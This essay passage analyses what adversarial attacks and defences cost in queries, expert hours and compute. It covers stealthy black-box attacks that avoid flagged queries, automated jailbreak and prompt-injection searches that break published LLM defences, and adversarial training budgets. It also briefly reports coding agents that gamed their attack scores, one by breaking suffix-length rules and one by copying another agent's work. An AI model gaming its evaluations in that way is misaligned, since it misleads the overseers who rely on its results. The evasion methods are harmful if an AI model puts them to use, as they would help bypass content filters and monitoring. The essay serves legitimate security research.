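where c₀ is the cost of any query and c_flagged the extra cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of Facebook and X in 2023, they guess that a flag costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, yet allowed 1,000 photographs in a single album.

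The usual attacks do badly by this measure. In tests on ResNet-50, 953 of HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries and 244 of RayS's 328 were flagged, meaning that the model still gave the original label. About half of the queries must be flagged, because binary search and random probes around a boundary land on the side with the original label about half the time.

The attacker can avoid most flags by approaching the boundary from the side where queries aren't flagged. Suppose the line between the two images has 10,000 positions. Binary search finds the boundary in about 14 queries, of which about seven are flagged. Starting at the altered image and moving one position at a time towards the original can take 10,000 queries, but the search ends at the first flag. A compromise is to move 100 positions at a time until the first flag, then go back 100 and move one at a time, which takes at most about 200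 queries and raises two flags.

Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks around such searches and tried one, a stealthy version of RayS, on a commercial nudity detector, using 200 images and a visible change of up to 32 out of 255. The original RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the stealthy version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. (The paper gives the increase in total queries as 1.21-fold, but its own counts make it 1.38.) The detector imposed no penalties, but if each account allowed seven violations, the original would use up 25 accounts and the stealthy version 12, making the stealthy version the better choice despite its extra queries. By the cost formula, it is cheaper once a flag costs about as much as an ordinary query.

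The tradeoff is much worse for HopSkipJump. The stealthy version cut flagged queries from 953 to about 611 but raised unflagged ones more than a thousandfold, to about 1.1 million. It is worthwhile only if avoiding one flag is worth more than about 3,300 ordinary queries, which is within the guessed range but far from certain.

Salmani and colleagues object that such attacks give no weight to unflagged queries. In their example, an attacker on X loses an account after ten violations and opens another whenever the daily limit runs out. A hundred flagged queries then use up ten accounts, while a million unflagged queries use up about 400. The example has several times more unflagged queries per flagged query than Debenedetti and colleagues' results, and it assumes the attacker won't wait for the daily limit to reset. With 611 flagged queries, the attacker needs 62 accounts anyway and could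 use them to send 1.1 million posts in about eight days. The original attack would use 96 accounts and finish within a day.

Their own framework takes the cost ratio c* as an input and changes two parts of the attack. First, the search tests a point 1/(c* + 1) of the way from the safe end instead of the midpoint, so a higher c* keeps the test point closer to the safe end. At c* = 1 this is ordinary binary search. At c* = 1,000, the total cost of binary search is about 2.5 times that of the new search. The second change moves the random probes of step 3 from the boundary into the safe region, where fewer of them are flagged. Each flagged probe then gets more weight in the average. If 90% of the probes pass, a flagged one counts nine times as much as an unflagged one.

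These changes reduced HopSkipJump's median distance from 23.7 to 12.3 and CGBA's from 10.0 to 6.2 when c* was 1,000 and the total budget was 250,000 units, with each unflagged query using one unit. At c* = 2 they made little difference. Salmani and colleagues report gains of up to 40%, although some of their results show larger ones. Their four adapted attacks beat the stealthy HopSkipJump even when only flagged queries counted. All these tests used research models. The method also assumes that the boundary is nearly flat close to the image, which may not hold for every model.

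An attack that raises fewer flags may still be detected. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flags are enough to alert a defender, who can then slow the account down, block it or have a person review it.

### Watching for similar queries

A service can also look for patterns across queries, whether or not it flags any of them individually. Debenedetti and colleagues mention two defences that do this, one from 2020 and Blacklight from 2022. HopSkipJump produces many similar queries for these defences to detect, because more than 90% of its queries are slightly shifted copies of an image on the boundary. Stealthy attacks may be even easier to detect, since they replace a few flagged queries with long series of nearly identical images. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of stealth doesn't account for these defences.

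Spreading the queries over many accounts helps the attacker if the service compares only queries from the same account, but not if it compares queries across all accounts.

The attacker can instead use a surrogate model. This takes no queries if the attacker already has a suitable one, but it is less reliable. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai in which only 18% of the targeted images transferred. The attacker can also train a surrogate on the hidden model's answers, a method that *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) traces to Papernot and colleagues. The training queries can be varied images, which a monitor for near-copies would be less likely to detect, and the attacker can reuse the surrogate for any number of attacks. But copying a content filter requires examples of what it flags, so some of the queries will still count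 against the account.

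## How much human work does an attack take?

Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at Sophos, argued on Twitter that most of a criminal's work may go into building the tool that generates an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues reprint the exchange, which began when Berlin's colleague Joshua Saxe explained why adversarial examples were not the team's first concern. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if someone used them at scale, and the attacker would then have to rewrite the program that generates the files. Battista Biggio, a well-known researcher on such attacks, replied that this depends on the attack, because his own attacks make changes that are legitimate in ordinary files. He also said that his group had never tried to get past a complete commercial product.

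Berlin's argument turns on how often the attacker can reuse the work:

cost per success = E / n + c

Here E is the cost of building the tool, n is the number of successes before the defender blocks it, and c is the cost of compute and queries per success. Suppose the tool takes ten days to build at $500 a day, and compute and queries cost one cent per success. If the defender blocks the tool after 100 successes, each success has cost $50.01 in total. If the defender blocks it after 100,000, each has cost six cents. A defender who reacts faster therefore raises the cost of each success without making the model more robust.

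### A contest scored by queries

A 2021 contest provides a rare record of how long such work takes. The organisers gave entrants the HTML of ten phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Entrants had to change the HTML so that each page still looked the same in a browser but got past seven detectors. They could not see inside the detectors. Each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing, and a page evaded it by scoring below 0.1. The organisers ranked entrants by the number of successful evasions and queries. The contest ran for 42 days, and four teams achieved the perfect score of 70.

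| Place | Team | Queries | First recorded submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two researchers from Kaspersky | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | Size not given | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | One person | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | Size not given, probably automated | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winners used 47% fewer queries than the third-placed entrant and 97% fewer than the fourth-placed team. But the two winners took 42 days, or 84 person-days, which is seven times the third-placed entrant's 12 (Apruzzese and colleagues put it at eight times). These are calendar days, since nobody recorded hours of work, and the winners may have started late. If they started only on day 31, they spent at most 24 person-days, which is still twice as many as the third-placed entrant.

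The winners' query count also leaves out what they learned from others. The leaderboard was public, so from day 12 every team knew that a perfect score was possible and that winning would take fewer than 608 queries. The winners wrote that they first considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries, but decided against it after seeing how few the leader had used. They relied instead on detailed knowledge of HTML. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the two lowest counts would probably not exist without the third-placed entrant's early result.

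The difference in queries is worth little money. At Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000, the winners' queries would have cost 77 cents and the third-placed entrant's $1.46. The winners worked at least 12 extra person-days to save 69 cents, which made sense only because the contest rewarded using fewer queries. The fourth-placed team's 9,982 queries would have cost $24, probably less than an hour of a security expert's time would cost. A real phisher might still want to use fewer queries if each one adds to the risk of detection, but the lower risk would have to justify the extra days of work.

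Expertise also decided an earlier round of the competition, held in 2020 on malware detection. Entrants submitted detectors, and attackers then had to get 50 malicious programs past them without changing what the programs did. The winning detector included a layer designed to counter attackers who probe it with queries, and it stopped 77% of the files it received. The winning attackers still got all 50 programs past every detector by embedding each one in another program, which is simple for someone who knows malware well.

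### What building an adaptive attack involves

In research, most of the human work goes into adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, divide the work on a defended image classifier into four steps:

1. Get the defended model to run, so that it takes an image and returns a probability for each class.
2. Make every part of it differentiable, so that the attacker can compute a gradient from the output back to the pixels.
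3. Take a single FGSM step to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend this to a many-step attack such as PGD.

The second step is often the hardest. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value before the classifier receives it. A tiny change to a pixel usually does not change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot improve the attack. The defence then looks robust even if the classifier is as weak as before. An attacker can get around this by applying the rounding in the forward pass but skipping it in the backward pass. Real defences may combine several such obstacles, some of them by accident, and the attacker has to work out which one blocks the gradient and what to replace it with.

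Getting a defence's code to run, the first step in attacking it, can take a long time. Carlini and colleagues found 211 papers that proposed sufficiently different defences and came with code, but they could get only 46 of the defences to work. Most of the rest still failed after a few hours of manual effort, usually because the code needed outdated software or lacked instructions. At three hours each, the 165 failures would have taken about 500 hours, or twelve working weeks.

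### Twelve defences attacked again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, put this kind of effort into attacking 12 published defences for language models. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a forbidden answer. Others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

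All the attacks repeat a loop of proposing inputs, scoring the results and using the best attempts to propose new ones. Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attack they expected to work best against each defence. In some cases they used a language model to propose the inputs and trained it on the scores with reinforcement learning. They gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defence and allowed it 32 sessions of five attempts for each task. In other cases they used a search program that varied the best earlier attempts with a language model. They also used GCG against one defence and let human contestants attack several others.

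The results varied less between kinds of defence than one might expect. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the search succeeded 96% of the time. The search succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. PIGuard, which checks inputs for hidden instructions, did best among the filters but still let 71% of attacks through.

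The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a harmless request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this check, and 95% of the time when given full details of the paper and the code. In this case, most of the success came from a general search program, which an attacker has to write only once.

Every attack still needed some human work. Nasr and colleagues had to design a score for each defence, and the attacking model sometimes found ways to raise the score without defeating the defence, in one case by repeating a phrase many times. They therefore checked all the attacks by hand, but they do not report how many hours any of this work took. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail at all. Their success rates are good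 evidence against the original claims of robustness, but do not measure how much labour or computing power an attack needs.

Success also depended on the model attacked. Without a defence, the search succeeded every time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a median of 13 queries. Against GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and between 47% and 81% with one. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports much lower success rates for hand-designed adaptive attacks on recent models: 2.1% for GPT-5 Mini, 5.6% for GPT-5.1 and 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It concludes that attack development currently lags behind defence development.

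The two results for GPT-5 Mini come from different test tasks, so they are not directly comparable. Much of the difference is probably because the search could send up to 800 queries per task and learn from each answer. Automation also doesn't always help much, as *APEX* (2026) reports that an automated adaptive attack on DeepSeek-V4-Flash did little better than the original attacks, though the trial covered only that one combination of attack and model.

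### People against a search program

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, including $8,000 for the winner. The contestants attacked AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. They wrote one input at a time and could watch how the agent reacted. The prizes come to less than $40 per participant, and most participants won nothing, so the total is a poor estimate of what the same work would cost in wages.

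In 29 scenarios, both the contestants and the search program attacked the same combination of model and defence.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |

In the first row, a scenario counts as broken if any contestant succeeded, and hundreds of people may have tried some scenarios. The search ran only once on each. Nasr and colleagues expect it would do considerably better with several runs, because its results vary a lot from run to run. The best contestant broke about two more scenarios than the search did. Only two other people tried all 29, and the search beat both. A large crowd clearly did better than one run of the search, but three people are too few to show whether a skilled individual usually would.

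The contest also shows how many attempts fail for each one that succeeds. Fewer than 1% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini when it was protected by Spotlighting, a defence that marks which text the model should trust. Many contestants were inexperienced, so experts might succeed more often.

### Does AI now do this work?

In early 2025, AI could do part of the work of an attack. Carlini and colleagues gave language models 75 defences for image classifiers to break. Twenty-four came from a Google self-study course, whose creators had rewritten known defences to make them easy to analyse. The other 51 were unmodified research code published by the original developers or other researchers. An attack counted as successful if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

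General-purpose coding agents, which can read files, write programs and run them, broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works through the four steps in order. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%) but only 6 of the 51 research defences, which the paper reports as 13%. (A figure caption gives 9 of 51.) With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 13 exercises (54%) and 11 research defences (21%). The model that did better on the exercises did worse on the research defences, so performance on the exercises was a poor guide to performance on real code.

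Much of the work lies in getting a defence to run in the required form, before any gradient is computed. Half of the newer model's 40 failures on the 51 research defences came at this step. It got 31 defences to run, made 22 of them differentiable, carried out a working FGSM step on 13 and completed a PGD attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, mainly because the models kept calling functions that this version does not have.

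An attempt on one defence cost $0.51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with OpenAI's o1, and took roughly 20 to 45 minutes. Including failed attempts, the cost per research defence broken was a little over $4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about $64 for o1, which broke three. Both figures are well below the cost of a researcher's day, but they exclude the work of building the agent and getting the defences to run.

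By 2026, coding agents were designing attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent, usually running on Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and scores of 33 published attacks from the same family as GCG. It wrote a new version, tested it within a fixed compute budget, read the results and repeated the process for about 100 rounds per run.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that checks whether messages are safe. On 40 harmful requests new to the agent, its best algorithm got 80% past the model, compared with 47.5% for the best published attack. A second, independent run reached 75%. Each attack could use up to 300,000 TFLOPs of computation, which would cost roughly $9 on a rented L40S GPU running at 4% of its peak speed.

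In a second test, the agent developed algorithms on three small models unrelated to the target. The best algorithm then succeeded on all 50 tasks against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. The strongest published attack succeeded on 82%, even after a standard tuning program had adjusted its settings. Nasr and colleagues had already broken this defence without using gradients, on a different kind of task. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a drop in the human work that attacks take than of a new weakness in the defence.

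The agents still depended heavily on earlier human research. Most of the improvement came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings, and new ideas were rare. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on one training task (lower is better) was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all 33 methods.

The agents also needed supervision. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random starting points. An agent running on GPT-5.5 looked at the solutions of another agent on the same computers and tried to build on them, so the researchers stopped it and restarted it from an earlier point. All these algorithms require the target's weights, which an outsider doesn't have for a closed commercial model.

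Other systems automate related parts of the job. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent rewrites a program that generates jailbreaks and keeps each change only if the score improves. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turns published descriptions of attacks into working code, with success rates that match those in the original papers. The strongest of these reproductions succeeded more than 90% of the time on up to eight of the ten models tested. An attacker using known methods may therefore no longer need someone who can follow the research to write the code.

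### Expert hours against deployed safeguards

Experts now need more time to defeat the further protections that commercial developers add around their models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a range of harmful requests. Computer Weekly reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

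The increase was steepest for requests related to biological weapons and other biological misuse. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the expert time needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, equivalent to going from ten minutes to almost seven hours. However, AISI found the rise only for certain models and kinds of request, and its specialists found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The comparison also predates the models released in 2026.

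Several hours of expert time cost much more than the compute for most of the attacks described so far. At an assumed $150 an hour, seven hours cost $1,050. But a universal jailbreak is reusable, so, as with Berlin's malware tool, the cost per request depends on how many times it is used. The labour costs about a dollar per request if the jailbreak works for 1,000 requests before the developer blocks it, but the full $1,050 if it works only once. AISI's testers were also specialists who had practised on many systems, and a beginner might need far longer or never succeed.

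## What does adversarial training cost for image classifiers?

Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes roughly 6 to 11 times as much computing time as ordinary training of the same classifier on the same images. Training with a one-step attack takes about twice as much as ordinary training, but it sometimes fails. Adversarial training also makes the classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, and this loss lasts as long as the classifier is in use.

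### One training step

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write the aim of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum. In the notation used so far, it is

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Here δ is the change to image xᵢ. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the most damaging change within the perturbation budget. The outer minimum is the developer's problem, to find weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD. One training step on a small batch of images, often 128, then runs as follows:

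1. Set δ to zero, or to random noise within the budget, for each image.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass to get the gradient with respect to the pixels, and change δ by one PGD step. Do this K times.
3. Run the altered images through the network with their correct labels, forward and backward, to get the gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Adjust the weights and move on to the next batch.

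The attack has to start again for every batch because the weights have changed in the meantime.

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. Adversarial training needs K such pairs for the attack and one for the weights, which gives a simple estimate:

cost of adversarial training / cost of ordinary training ≈ K + 1

Developers usually choose a K of 7 or 10, so the estimate is 8 or 11.

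### Why measured times differ

Timings by Wong and colleagues almost exactly match the estimate that training with a K-step attack takes K + 1 times as long as ordinary training. On one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU, a pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 104.9 seconds with a seven-step attack and 25.4 seconds with a one-step attack. A third method, which like ordinary training needs only one forward and one backward pass per batch, took 13.1 seconds. The seven-step and one-step attacks therefore took 8.0 and 1.9 times as long as the third method, compared with estimates of 8 and 2.

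Other measurements are much lower. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with and without a ten-step attack. Each run used two V100 GPUs and made 155 passes through the data.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.1 hours | 6.8 hours | 6.2 |
| WideResNet-28x10 | 2.2 hours | 14.7 hours | 6.7 |

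The estimate of 11 is probably too high here because it treats all backward passes alike. The K attack steps can skip the weight gradients, so each takes about as much compute as two forward passes, while the final weight update takes as much as three. The ratio becomes (2K + 3) / 3, or 7.7 for K = 10.

The rest of the gap may come from work done once per batch with or without an attack, such as loading images and updating the weights. If this work took up 22% of ordinary training time for ResNet-50 and 15% for the larger WideResNet, the ratios would fall to the measured 6.2 and 6.7. Without the saving on weight gradients, this work would have to take up more than 40% for both models, which seems less likely.

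Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give a factor of nine for ten-step training. Their loss also includes the unaltered images. One more forward and backward pass for these would raise 7.7 to 8.7, so their figure is consistent with the same reasoning.

The difference in dollars is small for networks of this size. If a V100 rented for $1.55 an hour, which is what Nebius charges for an L40S, Gupta and colleagues' ResNet-50 would cost about $3.40 to train normally and $21 adversarially.

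### Reusing gradients

The best-known ways to reduce the computation date from 2019 and 2020. "Free" adversarial training gets the gradients for the weights and the pixels from the same backward pass, because a pass for the weights already does nearly all the computation needed for the pixels. It uses the pixel gradient to update the perturbation δ and the weight gradient to update the weights, and repeats this m times on each batch. It makes only 1/m as many passes through the data, which keeps the total computation at the level of ordinary training.

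The attack is weaker than PGD with m steps, since the weights change after every update to δ. Still, the method's developers trained an ImageNet classifier in two days on four P100 GPUs, and it kept 40% accuracy under PGD. When Wong and colleagues ran the published program on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, it took 52 hours, or 39 with half-precision arithmetic, which stores numbers with fewer digits. Gupta and colleagues warn that a badly chosen setting can sharply reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so a developer may need several runs, which would use up part of the time saved.

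### One step from a random start

Wong and colleagues' "fast" adversarial training uses a single FGSM step that starts from random noise within the budget. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 in six minutes on one GPU. The original PGD program took 83 hours on the same hardware to reach similar robustness. They also trained an ImageNet classifier to 43% robust accuracy at ε = 2/255 in 12 hours on four GPUs.

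Most of that speed-up comes from two techniques unrelated to the attack. Wong and colleagues used half-precision arithmetic and a schedule that raises and then lowers the size of the weight updates, so that training needs fewer passes through the data. Both come from competitions to speed up ordinary training, and they also help the other methods. The table gives the time each method needs to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with these techniques.

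| Method | Passes through the data | Seconds per pass | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps | 10 | 104.9 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| Fast, one step | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 |

With the new techniques and a different network, PGD training became 284 times faster. Replacing PGD with a single random-start step made training only another 2.8 times faster. Free training lost its advantage because it could not cut the number of passes as much.

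Wong and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the one-step method is as effective as PGD training. With 40 passes, seven-step PGD reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes. The best one-step run reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. On ImageNet, fast training matched the robust accuracy of free training at ε = 2/255, but its accuracy on ordinary images was 3.5 percentage points lower.

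### Attacking later or less often

A developer can also save computation by leaving out the attacks early in training. Gupta and colleagues tested a finished classifier on adversarial examples made against earlier versions of it during training. Those from the first part of training affected it hardly more than ordinary images, so the computation used to make them was mostly wasted. They therefore train on ordinary images until the loss levels off before starting the attacks, which cuts training time by a factor of up to 2.5 with similar or better accuracy. If the switch comes too late, the classifier has already settled and adapts poorly to the attacks.

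Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack only a quarter of each batch, mainly the images that the classifier separates least clearly from another class. Training on CIFAR-10 took 198.5 minutes, compared with 255.6 for full PGD training. This is a 1.3-fold speedup, although they call it nearly twofold. The reduction in passes through the network should have made training almost three times as fast, so choosing the images and other fixed work must have taken up much of the gain. Robust accuracy was slightly higher than with full PGD training, at 40.3% against 38.0%. Both figures are low for this benchmark, and even the classifier trained without attacks kept 11.6%, which suggests that the test attack was weak.

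### When one-step training collapses

Training on a one-step attack can fail abruptly, in a way Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. In some of their runs, a reasonably robust classifier lost all its accuracy under PGD within a couple of passes through the data but still resisted the one-step attack.

The starting point and the step size largely determine whether robust accuracy collapses. When training started from zero, the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 85.2% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% under PGD. With a random start, it reached 85.3% and 44.0%. A step a quarter larger than ε raised robust accuracy to 46.1%. A step of twice ε reduced it to 0% but gave 86.1% on ordinary images, so a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have picked a collapsed model.

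Wong and colleagues suspect that the training attacks are too uniform. When FGSM starts from zero, it moves nearly every pixel value up or down by exactly ε. The network never trains on smaller changes, so it may learn to resist only changes of that size. Consistent with this, PGD attacks on a collapsed classifier tended to produce changes between zero and ε, while attacks on a sound one produced changes close to ε.

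Running a five-step PGD attack on one batch after each pass through the training data is enough to detect the collapse, and it takes little compute. The developer can then stop training and keep the last version from before the collapse. With this method, the run with the zero start reached 38.9% robust accuracy, but its ordinary accuracy was lower, at 71.1%, because training ended early.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and improving fast adversarial training*, instead add a penalty, GradAlign, to the loss. The penalty applies when the gradients at neighbouring points within the budget differ in direction, which makes a single step a poor guide to the worst change. They report that GradAlign prevents the collapse, but later tests show that it takes a lot of computation.

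When one-step training works, the robustness appears genuine. Wong and colleagues tested two small networks trained on handwritten digits, using a solver that checks every possible change within the budget. At ε = 0.1, the proven robust accuracy was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. The solver is too slow for networks of practical size, so the evidence for those still comes from attacks.

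### Which fast methods match PGD training?

Researchers have since proposed many other one-step methods, but have usually tested them on different networks and with different training schedules. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods, each run three times on the same small network (a variant of ResNet-18) with 100 passes through the data and no additional images. The table shows nine of them on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. "Clean" is accuracy on ordinary images and "robust" is accuracy under AutoAttack, both in per cent.

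| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Minutes | Tiny-ImageNet clean | Tiny-ImageNet robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4 | 50.5 | 117 | 48.1 | 19.8 | 476 |
| PGD without it | 85.4 | 44.3 | 116 | 51.4 | 17.0 | 476 |
| NuAT | 81.0 | 50.1 | 49 | 26.6 | 10.2 | 255 |
| LIET | 80.7 | 50.0 | 43 | 44.8 | 19.9 | 191 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7 | 49.9 | 44 | 47.9 | 19.6 | 187 |
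| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5 | 48.6 | 30 | 43.6 | 18.7 | 167 |
| GradAlign | 79.4 | 48.0 | 94 | 45.4 | 17.9 | 599 |
| Free | 75.2 | 44.3 | 33 | 36.1 | 13.5 | 138 |
| Fast (random start) | 77.7 | 43.1 | 32 | 43.9 | 16.3 | 135 |

Weight averaging uses a running average of the weights from training as the final model. It adds almost no computation and raised the robust accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 by six points. The fast methods also use it, so the right comparison for them is the first row, which includes weight averaging. Compared with the second row, which doesn't, most of them would seem to beat PGD with a fraction of the computation.

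LIET and FGSM-PGI come closest to PGD, reaching about the same robust accuracy on both collections in roughly 40% of the time. However, LIET loses accuracy on ordinary images, by 3.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet and 7 on CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes. FGSM-PGI keeps more of that accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, but it starts each attack from gradient information saved earlier in training and needs 18.6 gigabytes of GPU memory there, compared with 4.6 for PGD. Pan and Yao are among LIET's developers, though they have published the code and full results.

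A method that works well on one dataset may work poorly on another. NuAT was the most robust of the one-step methods on CIFAR-10 but the least robust on Tiny-ImageNet, where it took more than half as long as PGD and reached about half the robust accuracy. Results also varied between runs of the same method. A method called ELLE averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.3 points across three runs, so at least one run had probably collapsed. The standard deviation was 5.3 points for Wong and colleagues' random start, compared with 0.15 for PGD with averaging.

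GradAlign took longer than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet and produced a less robust classifier. A developer who wants predictable results on a new set of images may still do best to use PGD, or to plan for several attempts with a method that needs less compute.

### What large budgets buy

The networks in that benchmark are small, and a larger budget can make networks much more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a record in 2024, with 93.7% accuracy on ordinary images. Their training run included 300 million different images from an image generator, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Training took more than 10²¹ floating-point operations, which would take about 7,700 hours on an L40S at a tenth of its peak speed, or $12,000 at Nebius's price.

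To find out how best to spend such a budget, they trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the formula

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and L the loss, in this case a mix of ordinary and adversarial loss. A, α and β are constants. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images, and E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. With good images, the best N and D grow at nearly the same rate. For ten times the compute, a developer should use a network about three times as large and slightly more than three times as many images.

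Earlier record holders used networks that were too large and trained them on too little data. With the same training compute as the previous record by this method, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.6%, compared with the record's 70.7%. The smaller network also takes less compute to run, which matters if it will classify millions of images. A developer can halve the best network size for a given loss by using about 10% more training compute.

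By the same formula, scale alone would not solve the problem, because robust accuracy levels off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times their scale of 10²¹. That would take 25,000 of the GPUs used in 2024 about 3,000 years. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and better algorithms could change it, but the next few percentage points will clearly require a lot of compute.

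Part of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered test images that the best classifier got wrong. In 727 of them, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer clearly applied, and some plainly showed a different object. The team estimated average human accuracy on all 10,000 altered images at 90.5%, assuming that people would correctly label every image that the classifier did. Excluding the 727 images raises the classifier's own accuracy to 79.5%. Three judges from the same laboratory are a small sample, but the 90.5% estimate is close to the level where the formula flattens out.

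Large collections of generated images also make the scores harder to interpret. Pan and Yao note that the top entries on RobustBench, the public ranking of robust classifiers, increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of generated images. They argue that some of these images may closely resemble the test images and inflate the results. If so, the 2024 record would partly reflect the image generator used.

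### Is robust training 100 to 1,000 times as expensive?

Some published figures are much higher than these. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, write that robust training "can easily be 100 times to over 1000 times as expensive computationally". They cite only Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper on PGD training for this claim. The 2025 version of Raff and colleagues' paper keeps the broader argument that many threats do not justify the cost of robustness.

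Wong and colleagues report that Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 attack steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on handwritten digits. By the estimate that K attack steps multiply the computation of ordinary training by K + 1, the factors are 8 and 41. The measurements do not support a factor of 100 for the same network and data. That would require 99 steps per batch, about ten times the usual number, and a factor of 1,000 would require 999.

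The computation used by two training runs can differ by a factor in the hundreds when they differ in more than whether they use adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their record classifier on 500 million images, counting repeats, while Gupta and colleagues' 155 passes through CIFAR-10 come to 7.75 million. The record run therefore processed 65 times as many images. Because the attack multiplies the computation per image by nine, that run took about 580 times as much computation as an ordinary run of 155 passes with the same network. A developer who wants a more robust version of an existing classifier does not need that much computation. The choice of training program can matter just as much, as the 284-fold difference between two PGD runs shows.

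Raff and colleagues also mention expertise and regular retraining. Retraining every quarter raises the cost of both kinds of model, which widens the gap in dollars but leaves the ratio unchanged. The need for expertise is a stronger argument, because none of these timings include salaries or failed runs. Using Gupta and colleagues' ratio of 6.2 for ResNet-50, a developer could reach a factor of about 100 if adversarial training took 16 full runs and ordinary training took one. That may happen to a beginner, but "easily" overstates how likely it is.

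### Lost accuracy and unfamiliar attacks

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which is often a bigger drawback than the extra computing time. In Ye and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 89.3% with ordinary training to 78.7% with full PGD training, so the classifier made about twice as many mistakes. At those rates, a service that classifies a million images a day would make about 106,000 more mistakes daily, even if nobody attacked it.

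According to the usual explanation, which Raff and colleagues give, adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images because it teaches the network to ignore many weak statistical cues that ordinary classifiers use. These cues help on average, but an attacker can easily reverse them. The drop in accuracy tends to grow with the perturbation budget, ε. When Wong and colleagues doubled ε from 2/255 to 4/255 on ImageNet, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 60.9% to 55.5%.

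More compute can recover some of the lost accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier reaches 93.7% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which is much closer to the nearly 100% that the best ordinary classifiers get, but still means about 630 mistakes per 10,000 images. At present, a developer who wants robustness has to accept both extra computing time and some loss of accuracy.

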